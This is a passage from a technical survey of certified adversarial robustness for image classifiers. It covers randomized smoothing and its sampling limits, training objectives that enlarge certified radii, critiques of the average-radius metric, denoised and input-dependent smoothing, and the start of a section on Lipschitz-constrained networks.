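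Estimating p_A by sampling makes the certified radius smaller. If p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the exact radius is 0.64. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy samples are assigned to the top class, the certified radius is 0.63, but with 900 of 1,000 it is only 0.56.

The confidence bound also limits the certified radius when the network assigns every noisy copy the same class. With n unanimous copies the bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ, even if the network returns the same class for every possible input and the true radius is infinite. Using ten times as many copies raises the limit only to 4.3σ.

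The error rate α applies to each image separately, so for any given image the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Published certified accuracies usually ignore these possible errors. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns such a score into a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. For a score of 49% on 500 images, the correction subtracts about one percentage point.

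Certification took 15 seconds per image for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. At that speed, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, so the ImageNet scores come from samples of the validation set. With 100 noisy copies, prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds, and the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 65% of the images and abstained on 12%.

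The theorem covers the ideal smoothed classifier, but in practice users run a sampled approximation of it. An adversary can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that lowers p_A to slightly above 1/2. The ideal classifier's prediction stays the same, but the sampled version will often abstain if it uses few samples. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which p_A exceeds the other classes' probabilities by a margin.

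### Why a network trained on clean images certifies little

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful certificate requires the network to classify most noisy copies correctly. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The length varies little between draws, so almost no noisy copy is close to the original.

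Maximum-likelihood training on clean images gives the network no information about inputs that far away. If heavy noise causes a network to classify every noisy picture as a frog, the smoothed classifier certifies "frog" for every CIFAR-10 image at the largest radius that sampling allows, but it is right on only a tenth of them.

Training on noisy copies, known as noise augmentation, is the standard remedy. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet dropped sharply without it. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found that smoothing was ineffective without noise augmentation, while noise augmentation provided some resistance to attacks even without smoothing. Cohen and colleagues kept σ at 0.5 for certification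 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy fell whenever the training noise differed from the certification noise, and too little training noise seemed to be worse than too much.

### Noise augmentation as maximum likelihood

Noise augmentation uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on x + e instead of x. Cohen and colleagues justify it as approximate maximum-likelihood training of the smoothed classifier. The ideal objective would maximise

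Σ_i log P( f(x_i + e) = y_i ),

the log-probability that the base classifier returns the right label under noise. For any single noisy copy the answer is simply right or wrong, so, like the error count, it gives no usable gradient. Replacing this outcome with the softmax probability p(y_i | x_i + e) gives a usable objective:

Σ_i log E_e[ p(y_i | x_i + e) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a model that averages its softmax probabilities over the noise. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

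log E_e[ p(y_i | x_i + e) ] ≥ E_e[ log p(y_i | x_i + e) ].

The right-hand side is the negative cross-entropy on noisy copies, so minimising this cross-entropy maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the averaged model.

The two sides are equal only if the network gives the true class the same probability on every noisy copy. If the probability is 0.9 on half the copies and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.5 and its negative logarithm is 0.69, but the noise-augmented loss is 1.20. The bound is convenient because one random copy per image gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, while the logarithm of an average has no such simple estimate.

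Even exact maximum likelihood would not maximise the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the log-likelihood by 0.18 and adds 0.13 to the radius. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the log-likelihood by only 0.10 but adds 0.52 to the radius. Likelihood training thus gives the optimiser little reason to make an already reliable answer nearly unanimous, though this is where the radius grows fastest. (The next section covers objectives designed to enlarge it.)

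### The accuracy lost to noise

Cohen and colleagues trained 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks at four noise levels, using the same σ for training and certification. The last column gives the largest radius that can be certified when the network assigns the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies of an input.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
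|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small radii. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The certified accuracies of zero are all at radii beyond the sampling limit, so they do not show that the networks are fragile there.

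Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable once the noise is large enough. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance D apart, and the base classifier labels noisy copies of each correctly with probability p. The theorem's limit on how fast a probability can fall implies that p is at most Φ(D/(2σ)). For D = 1, this bound is 0.98 at σ = 0.25, 0.84 at σ = 0.5 and 0.69 at σ = 1. The certified radius cannot exceed D/2 at any noise level, so for this pair more noise lowers the limit on accuracy without raising the limit on the radius.

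Gao and colleagues proved more generally that, beyond a noise threshold that depends on the training images and the noise distribution, noise augmentation shrinks the set of labellings that a class of models can fit without error. The models may then be unable to fit a dataset that they could fit perfectly without noise. The smaller set also limits how much the models can overfit. In experiments that included randomly labelled data, more noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy but considerably reduced accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The theorem shows that accuracy can fall because the noise rules out good classifiers, but not how much of the drop in the table has this cause.

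One way to recover clean accuracy is to smooth only some predictions. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines a smoothed 50-layer network with a larger, unsmoothed one and chooses between them for each ImageNet image based on the smoothed network's uncertainty. The choice must also be robust, so the method smooths it too and certifies the smaller of the radii for the choice and the smoothed prediction. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed network alone had 57.2% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. One setting of the combination had 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the unsmoothed network's stronger architecture, and that network's predictions have no certificate.

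### Why smoothing struggles with ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε in d dimensions has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and covering 8/255 requires 1.74. From the table, the best certified accuracy is between 43% and 61% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 and at most 14% at 1.74. In the equal-tuning comparison, MTL-IBP reached about 64% at 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. On full-resolution ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only a third of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

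Three papers from 2020 showed that a different noise distribution cannot solve this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. They considered a base classifier that uses only the sum of the input values. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√d, and changing every value by ε shifts the sum by εd. A change of order σ/√d per value can therefore change the prediction. With top-two probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their bound allows at most about three times the ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise certifies.

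Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. They showed that any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to the input dimension d in at least 99% of the coordinates. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise and p_A = 0.99, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 5.2 on ImageNet.

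*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result, which even allows the noise distribution to vary with the input. It requires only that some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart after smoothing. If the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise, the ℓ∞ radius then cannot exceed the order of 1/√d. The choice of noise can still matter for other norms. Against ℓ1 perturbations, which are measured by the sum of the absolute changes, uniform noise in a cube gave 59% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, compared with 39% for the earlier Laplace noise.

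These theorems are less decisive for images than they may seem. The condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem covers pairs of images that differ in a single colour value, which an image classifier does not need to distinguish. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ at the same accuracy. By this argument, σ can grow in proportion to √d, the rate that Blum and colleagues show to be necessary, and the certified ℓ∞ radius neither shrinks nor grows with resolution. Higher resolution alone will therefore not make smoothing competitive at 8/255.

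Yang and colleagues suggest using more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities. An existing method that does this took about a hundred times as long as standard certification.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Several methods from 2026 avoid running the network thousands of times per image, and each changes what the certificate guarantees.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with an approximation called Laplace-bridged smoothing. They treat the network up to its last layer as linear around the image, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes Gaussian noise in the logits. They convert the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and sample from that instead of running the network again. The same kind of confidence bound then gives a radius. On small devices such as a Raspberry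 Pi 4, certification was up to 494 times faster, and they report better certified accuracy than standard smoothing without any noise augmentation.

The confidence bound covers random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual behaviour under noise. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has length 28 on CIFAR-10. Two networks that behave identically around the clean images would receive the same certificate even if they behaved very differently at that distance. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for their radii, but any such argument must assume that the approximation is good, which the original theorem does not.

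In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the clean image. Its training targets are the class counts from ordinary sampling. On held-out images, they compare the network's top probability with a lower confidence bound from sampling and choose an offset large enough to cover the overestimate on, say, 95% of them. For a new image, they subtract the offset from the predicted probability before computing the radius. If the prediction is 0.99 and the offset 0.04, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.82 instead of 1.16. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling, and the computation saved per image made up for the initial computation after about 100,000 images.

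This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images from the same distribution as the held-out ones. With ordinary sampling, the error rate is at most 0.1% on every image, but here the radius could always be wrong for a particular kind of image if such images are rare enough. The guarantee also assumes that the new image comes from the same distribution, so it does not cover an image that an adversary has already altered.

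Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deal with altered inputs directly. They approve or reject each prediction using a test that needs little computation, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average over clean images and for any allowed perturbation, the test approves a changed prediction for at most a share α of inputs. Only the clean images need to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

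On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, this test approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for standard smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies. It needed 51 passes through the network, 50 of them to choose the label. When ordinary certification was used on the predictions the test rejected, the total share approved rose to 72%, with an average of 829 passes. The radius is small, and standard smoothing needs a p_A of only 0.61 to certify it. An α of 0.05 also allows an adversary to succeed every time on a fixed 5% of images, which could all belong to one class.

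## Objectives that enlarge the certified radius of smoothed classifiers

Noise augmentation computes the loss on each noisy copy separately, but the certified radius depends on the share of copies that get the right label. Take two classes and noise with σ = 0.5. One network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of an image. Another gives the true class 0.99 on 78% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest. Both have an average cross-entropy of about 0.51, so noise augmentation does not favour either. But the first network classifies every copy correctly, so only the number of copies sampled limits its certified radius. With 100,000 copies, that radius is about 1.9, while the second network's is 0.39.

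A better objective must also deal with images that noise has made unclassifiable. At σ = 0.5, a smoothed network trained with noise augmentation still misclassifies about 31% of CIFAR-10 test images. To raise the true class's probability on such an image, the network may have to memorise particular noise patterns, or move the decision boundary towards images of other classes and shrink their radii. Training on the image then makes the classifier worse overall.

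### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Let F_y(x) be the softmax probability that the network gives the true class y. Their method, SmoothAdv, draws m noise vectors e_i and uses PGD to search for

x̂ = argmax_(‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε) −log[ (1/m) Σ_i F_y(x′ + e_i) ].

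The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the copies x̂ + e_i, with the same noise vectors.

The average is inside the logarithm, so the attack lowers the smoothed probability. Cohen and colleagues had suggested attacking the average of the separate losses, but found it ineffective. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. With the average inside the logarithm, the first copy's margin has about nine times as much influence on the gradient as the second's. With separate losses, the second copy's margin has about ten times as much influence as the first's. But the network already misclassifies the second copy, so attacking it further barely affects the smoothed prediction.

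Each training step needs about m(T + 1) forward and backward passes per image, where T is the number of attack steps. With m = 4 and T = 10, that is 44 passes, compared with one for noise augmentation. The extra computation trains the network to keep the true class likely at the worst nearby point as well as at the image itself. Attacking the base classifier instead, as in standard adversarial training, gave noticeably smaller certified radii.

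Salman and colleagues compared their best network at each radius with the best one from Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5.

SmoothAdv attacks every image with the same ε, including those the smoothed classifier already gets wrong, and then trains on the original label. Cross-entropy has its largest gradients on these misclassified images.

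### A hinge on the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the radius directly into the loss. Let q_y be the true class's softmax probability averaged over k noisy copies, and q_B the highest average of any other class. The loss is

−log q_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[correct], with ξ = Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_B).

The first term estimates the negative log-likelihood of the averaged model. The second is a hinge loss on the radius σξ/2. The factor 1[correct] is 1 if the true class has the highest average probability and 0 otherwise.

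The hinge term's gradient is largest at high probabilities, where the likelihood term's gradient is smallest. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 5.7 at 0.9, 37 at 0.99 and almost 300 at 0.999, while the slope of the logarithm falls from 2 to about 1 over the same range. The hinge's gradients would explode without a cap, so the hinge turns off once ξ reaches a constant γ. With two classes and the usual γ = 8, this happens at a radius of 4σ, just above the 3.8σ that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

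MACER averages probabilities instead of counting correct copies, and the two can give very different radii. The network that gives the true class 0.6 on every copy would have a radius of only 0.13 by this formula. Zhai and colleagues therefore multiply the logits in the hinge by 16, which raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.998 and the radius from 0.13 to 1.48.

For a misclassified image, only the likelihood term remains, so MACER's loss rewards a larger radius only around correct predictions. However, the hinge term can take effect before an image can be certified. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with a separate runner-up can give a positive radius even if the top class has a probability below one half. With top and runner-up probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of 0.15, but the usual certification procedure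 abstains.

MACER trains without adversarial attacks. With 16 noisy copies per image, an epoch of MACER on CIFAR-10 took 504 seconds, compared with 31 for noise augmentation and 1,990 for SmoothAdv. MACER trained for more epochs, so the difference in total training time was proportionally smaller, at 62 hours compared with 83 for SmoothAdv.

Zhai and colleagues also reported the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. At σ = 0.25, their figures were 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv. In a later evaluation of the published networks, SmoothAdv scored higher, with 0.544 against 0.531 for MACER.

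### Rewarding agreement between noisy copies

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, start from the fact that a network with the same output on every noisy copy has the largest possible radius, however confident that output is. Let F(x + e_i) be the vector of class probabilities on copy i and F̄ the average of these vectors. Their loss is

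(1/m) Σ_i [ CE(F(x + e_i), y) + λ · CE(F(x + e_i), F̄) ],

where CE is cross-entropy and the second term uses the average prediction as its target. That term equals the entropy of F̄ plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from F̄ to the individual predictions, so it penalises both an uncertain average and disagreement between copies. For the two networks in the opening example it is 0.67 and 1.15, so it favours the one with the larger radius.

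If the average is held fixed, the gradient with respect to a copy's logits is that copy's probabilities minus the average probabilities. Training on this term therefore moves the copies' predictions towards each other. The term needs only two copies and no adversarial attack. On MNIST, Jeong and Shin observed lower but more consistent confidence than with noise augmentation, whereas MACER produced much larger variations in the logits.

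The consistency term does not use the label. Jeong and Shin derive it from the share of images that are correctly classified but have too small a radius, then drop the condition of correctness to get an upper bound. The penalty therefore also falls when the noisy copies of an image agree on a wrong class. Suppose the true class of a two-class image has an average probability of 0.3 over the copies and a probability of 0.5 on one copy. The classification loss pushes the true logit on that copy up with strength 0.5, while the consistency term pushes it down with strength 0.2λ. At λ = 10, a typical setting for σ = 0.5, the downward push is four times as strong, so training tends to leave the image misclassified.

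### Mixing in points from other classes

A smoothed classifier that confidently predicts the wrong class near an image can limit the certified radius at that image. Suppose an attack point 2.0 away has a certified radius of 1.55 for the wrong class. The certified regions around the two points cannot overlap, so the radius at the image is at most 0.45. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) found that such points are common. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the true class had an average probability of 66% on clean images, but an attack of length 5 raised the average probability of the strongest wrong class to 82%.

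SmoothMix lowers this confidence. It follows the gradient of SmoothAdv's attack loss for T steps of length α without confining the result to a small ball. If x̃ is the final point and C the number of classes, the new training example is

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx̃, with target (1 − λ)F̄(x) + λ/C for each class,

where λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/2. If the average prediction gives the true class 0.9 and there are ten classes, the target for that class falls from 0.9 at the image to 0.5 halfway to x̃. The method uses only the nearer half of the line because x̃ may still look like the original class.

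The full objective adds the cross-entropy on noisy copies of these mixtures to the noise-augmented loss. Training on it flattens the prediction in the direction of the attack, which enlarges the region around the image where the classifier predicts the true class.

For an image the network can't classify, the mixture target starts from its own uncertain prediction instead of the label. The extra loss therefore doesn't train the network to be more confident than it can be, although the noise-augmented term still uses the label.

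A variant replaces the clean image with the first point of the attack and keeps the label, which adds a weak form of SmoothAdv with little extra computation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 34.5% to 37.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8%.

### Setting the demand by confidence

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, address the unclassifiable images directly. Their method, CAT-RS, draws M noisy copies, usually four, and uses the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly to decide what to demand:

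1. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂.
2. Sort the copies by cross-entropy and train only on the K with the lowest loss, or on one if K is zero.
3. If K = M, also search near each noise vector for one that makes the prediction worse, and train on the worst result.

With two correct copies out of four, K averages 2, so the network usually trains only on the easier copies, and the third step applies only one time in 16. With four correct copies, K is always 4 and the third step always applies.

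The loss in that step is

max_i max_(‖e_i* − e_i‖₂ ≤ ε) KL( ŷ ‖ F(x + e_i*) ),

where ŷ is the smoothed prediction of another network, trained earlier with noise augmentation. Ordinary sampling rarely finds a harmful noise vector once p_A is close to 1, although the last few errors determine the radius. The search supplies these rare cases. Unlike SmoothAdv, it changes each noise vector separately instead of shifting the image.

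In a test of a smaller network on 1,000 images at σ = 0.5, most of the gain in average certified radius came from the worst-case loss, which is computed by searching for harmful noise. Adding this loss to noise augmentation raised the radius from 0.523 to 0.694. Dropping the hardest copies and restricting the worst-case loss to confident images then raised it only to 0.710, while clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 57.7%.

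*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares how strongly easy and hard images influence training. It divides the average length of the weight gradient on easy images, those with p_A above one half, by the average length on hard ones. The ratio was 0.45 for noise augmentation, 0.78 for consistency regularisation, about 1.0 for both SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

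### Comparing certified accuracy at each radius

Sun and colleagues also evaluated the objectives under one protocol, using a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used published networks where available and retrained the others. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius for σ = 0.5, and the last column gives the average certified radius.

| Objective | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Average radius |
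|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 4.8% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 42.1% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 12.0% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 12.9% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 42.9% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 16.0% | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 20.5% | 0.738 |
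| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 20.6% | 0.757 |

The five specialised objectives all beat noise augmentation at radii of 0.5 and above, but none does at radius zero. At 0.5, they are within 1.2 points of one another. At 1.5, CAT-RS certifies almost three times as many images as noise augmentation.

Consistency regularisation gives much of the gain with little computation. Jeong, Kim and Shin measured its training time on one graphics processor at 8.7 hours, compared with 4.6 for noise augmentation, 23.1 for SmoothAdv and 25.3 for CAT-RS. SmoothMix took 12.5 hours with two copies per image and 33.3 with four. SmoothAdv took only five times as long as noise augmentation here, a much smaller ratio than Zhai and colleagues measured, so such ratios depend heavily on the settings and hardware.

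### What the average radius hides

The average radius, shown in the last column of the table, rises steadily, and researchers often used it to measure progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted the base model and claimed the best results. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

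The average gives far more weight to easy images because the radius grows rapidly as p_A approaches 1. In an example with ten test images, σ = 0.5 and no sampling error, one network has p_A = 0.99 on five images, has p_A = 0.6 on three and misclassifies two. Its radii are 1.16 on the first five images and 0.13 on the next three, so its average over all ten is 0.62. A second network has p_A = 0.999 on the five easy images but misclassifies the other five. Its average radius is 0.77, a quarter higher, although its clean accuracy is 50% instead of 80%. At a radius of 0.5, both networks certify the same five images.

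The ranking can even depend on the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on two equally common classes at σ = 1. One is constant, and the other has p_A = 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier's average radius is higher with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). It stays higher with more copies, even though the constant classifier is wrong on half the images.

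To test whether this weakness explains the reported progress, Sun and colleagues changed noise augmentation to favour easy images. They discarded images with a low p_A partway through training, repeated those with large radii more often, and searched for noise vectors of the same length that cause errors. At σ = 0.5, training discarded 20% of the images and the average radius reached 0.760, slightly above CAT-RS, but clean accuracy was only 59.3%. On ImageNet, a simpler version achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over noise augmentation.

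Some of the gains are real despite the critique. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the best σ separately for each radius, as a user with a fixed threat model would. With the best of the three noise levels they tested, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 50.0% for noise augmentation and 58.8% for CAT-RS, and at 1.0 it is 23.8% and 38.5%. These gains are far larger than the variation they found between runs of their own method, which was less than half a point. At 0.25 CAT-RS leads by only 1.4 points, and at radius zero it is five points behind noise augmentation.

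The progress since SmoothAdv is less certain. In the common comparison, SmoothAdv's best scores are 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 33.7% at radius 1.0, so CAT-RS seems clearly better at the larger radius. But in 2019 Salman and colleagues reported 58% and 38% for SmoothAdv, taking the best of a large collection of networks at each radius. Selecting networks this way inflates scores somewhat, but the higher results still suggest that careful tuning of SmoothAdv could close much of the gap with CAT-RS.

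Discarding images also helps to show when their learning signal is misleading. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone changed clean accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.4%, but raised certified accuracy from 45.7% to 49.5% at a radius of 0.5 and from 23.7% to 29.0% at 1.0. Also repeating easy images gave 68.5% clean accuracy and 51.0% certified accuracy at 0.5, better than any objective in the table at that radius, without using any attack. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%, so some images that seem impossible to classify under heavy noise are evidently still useful for training.

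Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set so readers can calculate certified accuracy at other sample sizes without rerunning the network. For one network at σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies and 99% confidence requires a p_A of at least 0.81. The network meets this condition on 31.6% of images, so that is its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% using 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

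### Removing the noise before classification

The objectives above train one network to deal with both the noise and the classes. Denoised smoothing divides the work by defining the base classifier as

f(x + e) = classifier(denoise(x + e)).

The certificate is valid regardless of the denoiser's quality, but a better denoiser raises p_A and therefore the radius. The classifier can use ordinary maximum-likelihood training on clean images, because the denoiser gives it inputs that look approximately clean.

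Salman and other colleagues proposed this approach in 2020 with denoisers made for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A diffusion model learns from mixtures of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Multiplying a smoothed input x + e by √a gives exactly such a mixture if

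σ² = (1 − a)/a.

For σ = 0.5, a should be 0.8 if both models use the same pixel scale. The diffusion model can then estimate the clean image in a single step, and neither it nor the classifier needs further training.

According to Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, diffusion denoisers, including the later methods DensePure and DiffSmooth, achieve the best certified accuracy at small radii. Splitting the work between a denoiser and a classifier is less effective under heavier noise. If a noisy input is equally likely to have come from a cat picture or a dog picture, a denoiser that minimises squared error returns the average of the two, which resembles nothing in the classifier's training set. Denoising cannot restore information that the noise has removed. It also adds computation to certification, because both the denoiser and the classifier must run on every noisy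 copy.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

A single σ suits some images better than others. If p_A for one image is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.9 at 0.5 and 0.65 at 1.0, the certified radii are 0.58, 0.64 and 0.39, so 0.5 is best. Another image might have p_A of 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 0.6 at 0.5, with radii of 0.21 and 0.13. Any fixed σ gives at least one of these images a smaller radius than it could have.

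Simply choosing the best σ for each input invalidates the certificate, because the attacked input may get a different σ. Take the previous section's one-coordinate classifier, which returns class 2 between −0.67 and 0.67 and class 1 elsewhere. At x = 1.0 with σ = 1, class 1 has a probability of 0.68, which gives a radius of 0.46. The point 0.6 is within that radius, but if σ is 0.25 there, class 2 has a probability of 0.61 and the prediction changes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) gives a similar counterexample to an earlier method that chose σ by optimisation.

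In high dimensions, the usual proof guarantees very little if σ differs even slightly. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has an average length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. At σ = 0.52 the average length is 28.8, about three standard deviations higher. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost every time and return a different prediction for each.

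Some earlier methods avoided the problem by storing each certified ball and its predicted class. They assigned that class to every later input in the ball and shrank new certified balls to keep them from overlapping the old ones. This preserves the certificates but makes predictions depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

Sun, Mao and Vechev instead require σ to stay constant near each input and certify that it does. Their method, dual randomized smoothing, has two stages:

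1. A first smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list. It uses a fixed noise level of its own, at least as large as any on the list, and ordinary sampling gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier predicts the class with the chosen σ and has its own radius R_c.

The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Within that distance every input gets the same σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. Each stage is allowed half of the total error rate. The chance that either fails is at most the sum of the two, so the overall confidence is unchanged. Horváth and colleagues had used the same principle to certify a choice between two networks.

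Suppose the first stage has a noise level of 1.0 and chooses σ = 0.5 with probability 0.98, so R_σ is 2.05. If the second stage has a p_A of 0.9, the final radius R_c is 0.64. If the first stage instead chooses σ = 0.5 with probability 0.6, R_σ falls to 0.25, which reduces R_c to 0.25.

The training objective for the first stage follows from the radius formula. For each training image, Sun, Mao and Vechev estimate the certified radius at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies, and label the image with the σ that gives the largest radius. The first stage learns to predict this label. Further rounds can improve the two stages in turn. Both stages use diffusion denoisers in the main experiments.

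In relative terms, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved on earlier methods with input-dependent noise by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet the gains were 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. Inference took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The first stage must use at least as much noise as the noisiest option on the list, so it has to recognise even the images that need little noise under heavy noise.

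## Margin losses for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Randomized smoothing limits how quickly a prediction can change, but it needs thousands of noisy copies of every image. A network can instead have such a limit built into its layers. A single forward pass then gives both the prediction and a certified radius, and the certificate holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

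Let F(x) be the vector of logits, and suppose its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is at most L:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

A perturbation δ changes the true class's logit by some amount a and a rival's logit by b, so it lowers the margin between them by b − a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, b − a is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) is at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin M of a correct prediction therefore falls by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change as long as

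‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one logit falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With L = 1, certification at the smallest radius requires a margin of 0.2. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

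Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant can have the same decision boundaries as ordinary networks. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. However, the limit does restrict the slope of the logits, and hence the size of the margins. A 1-Lipschitz network can be certified whatever loss it was trained on, but its certified radii will be tiny if its margins are.

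### Keeping the layers 1-Lipschitz

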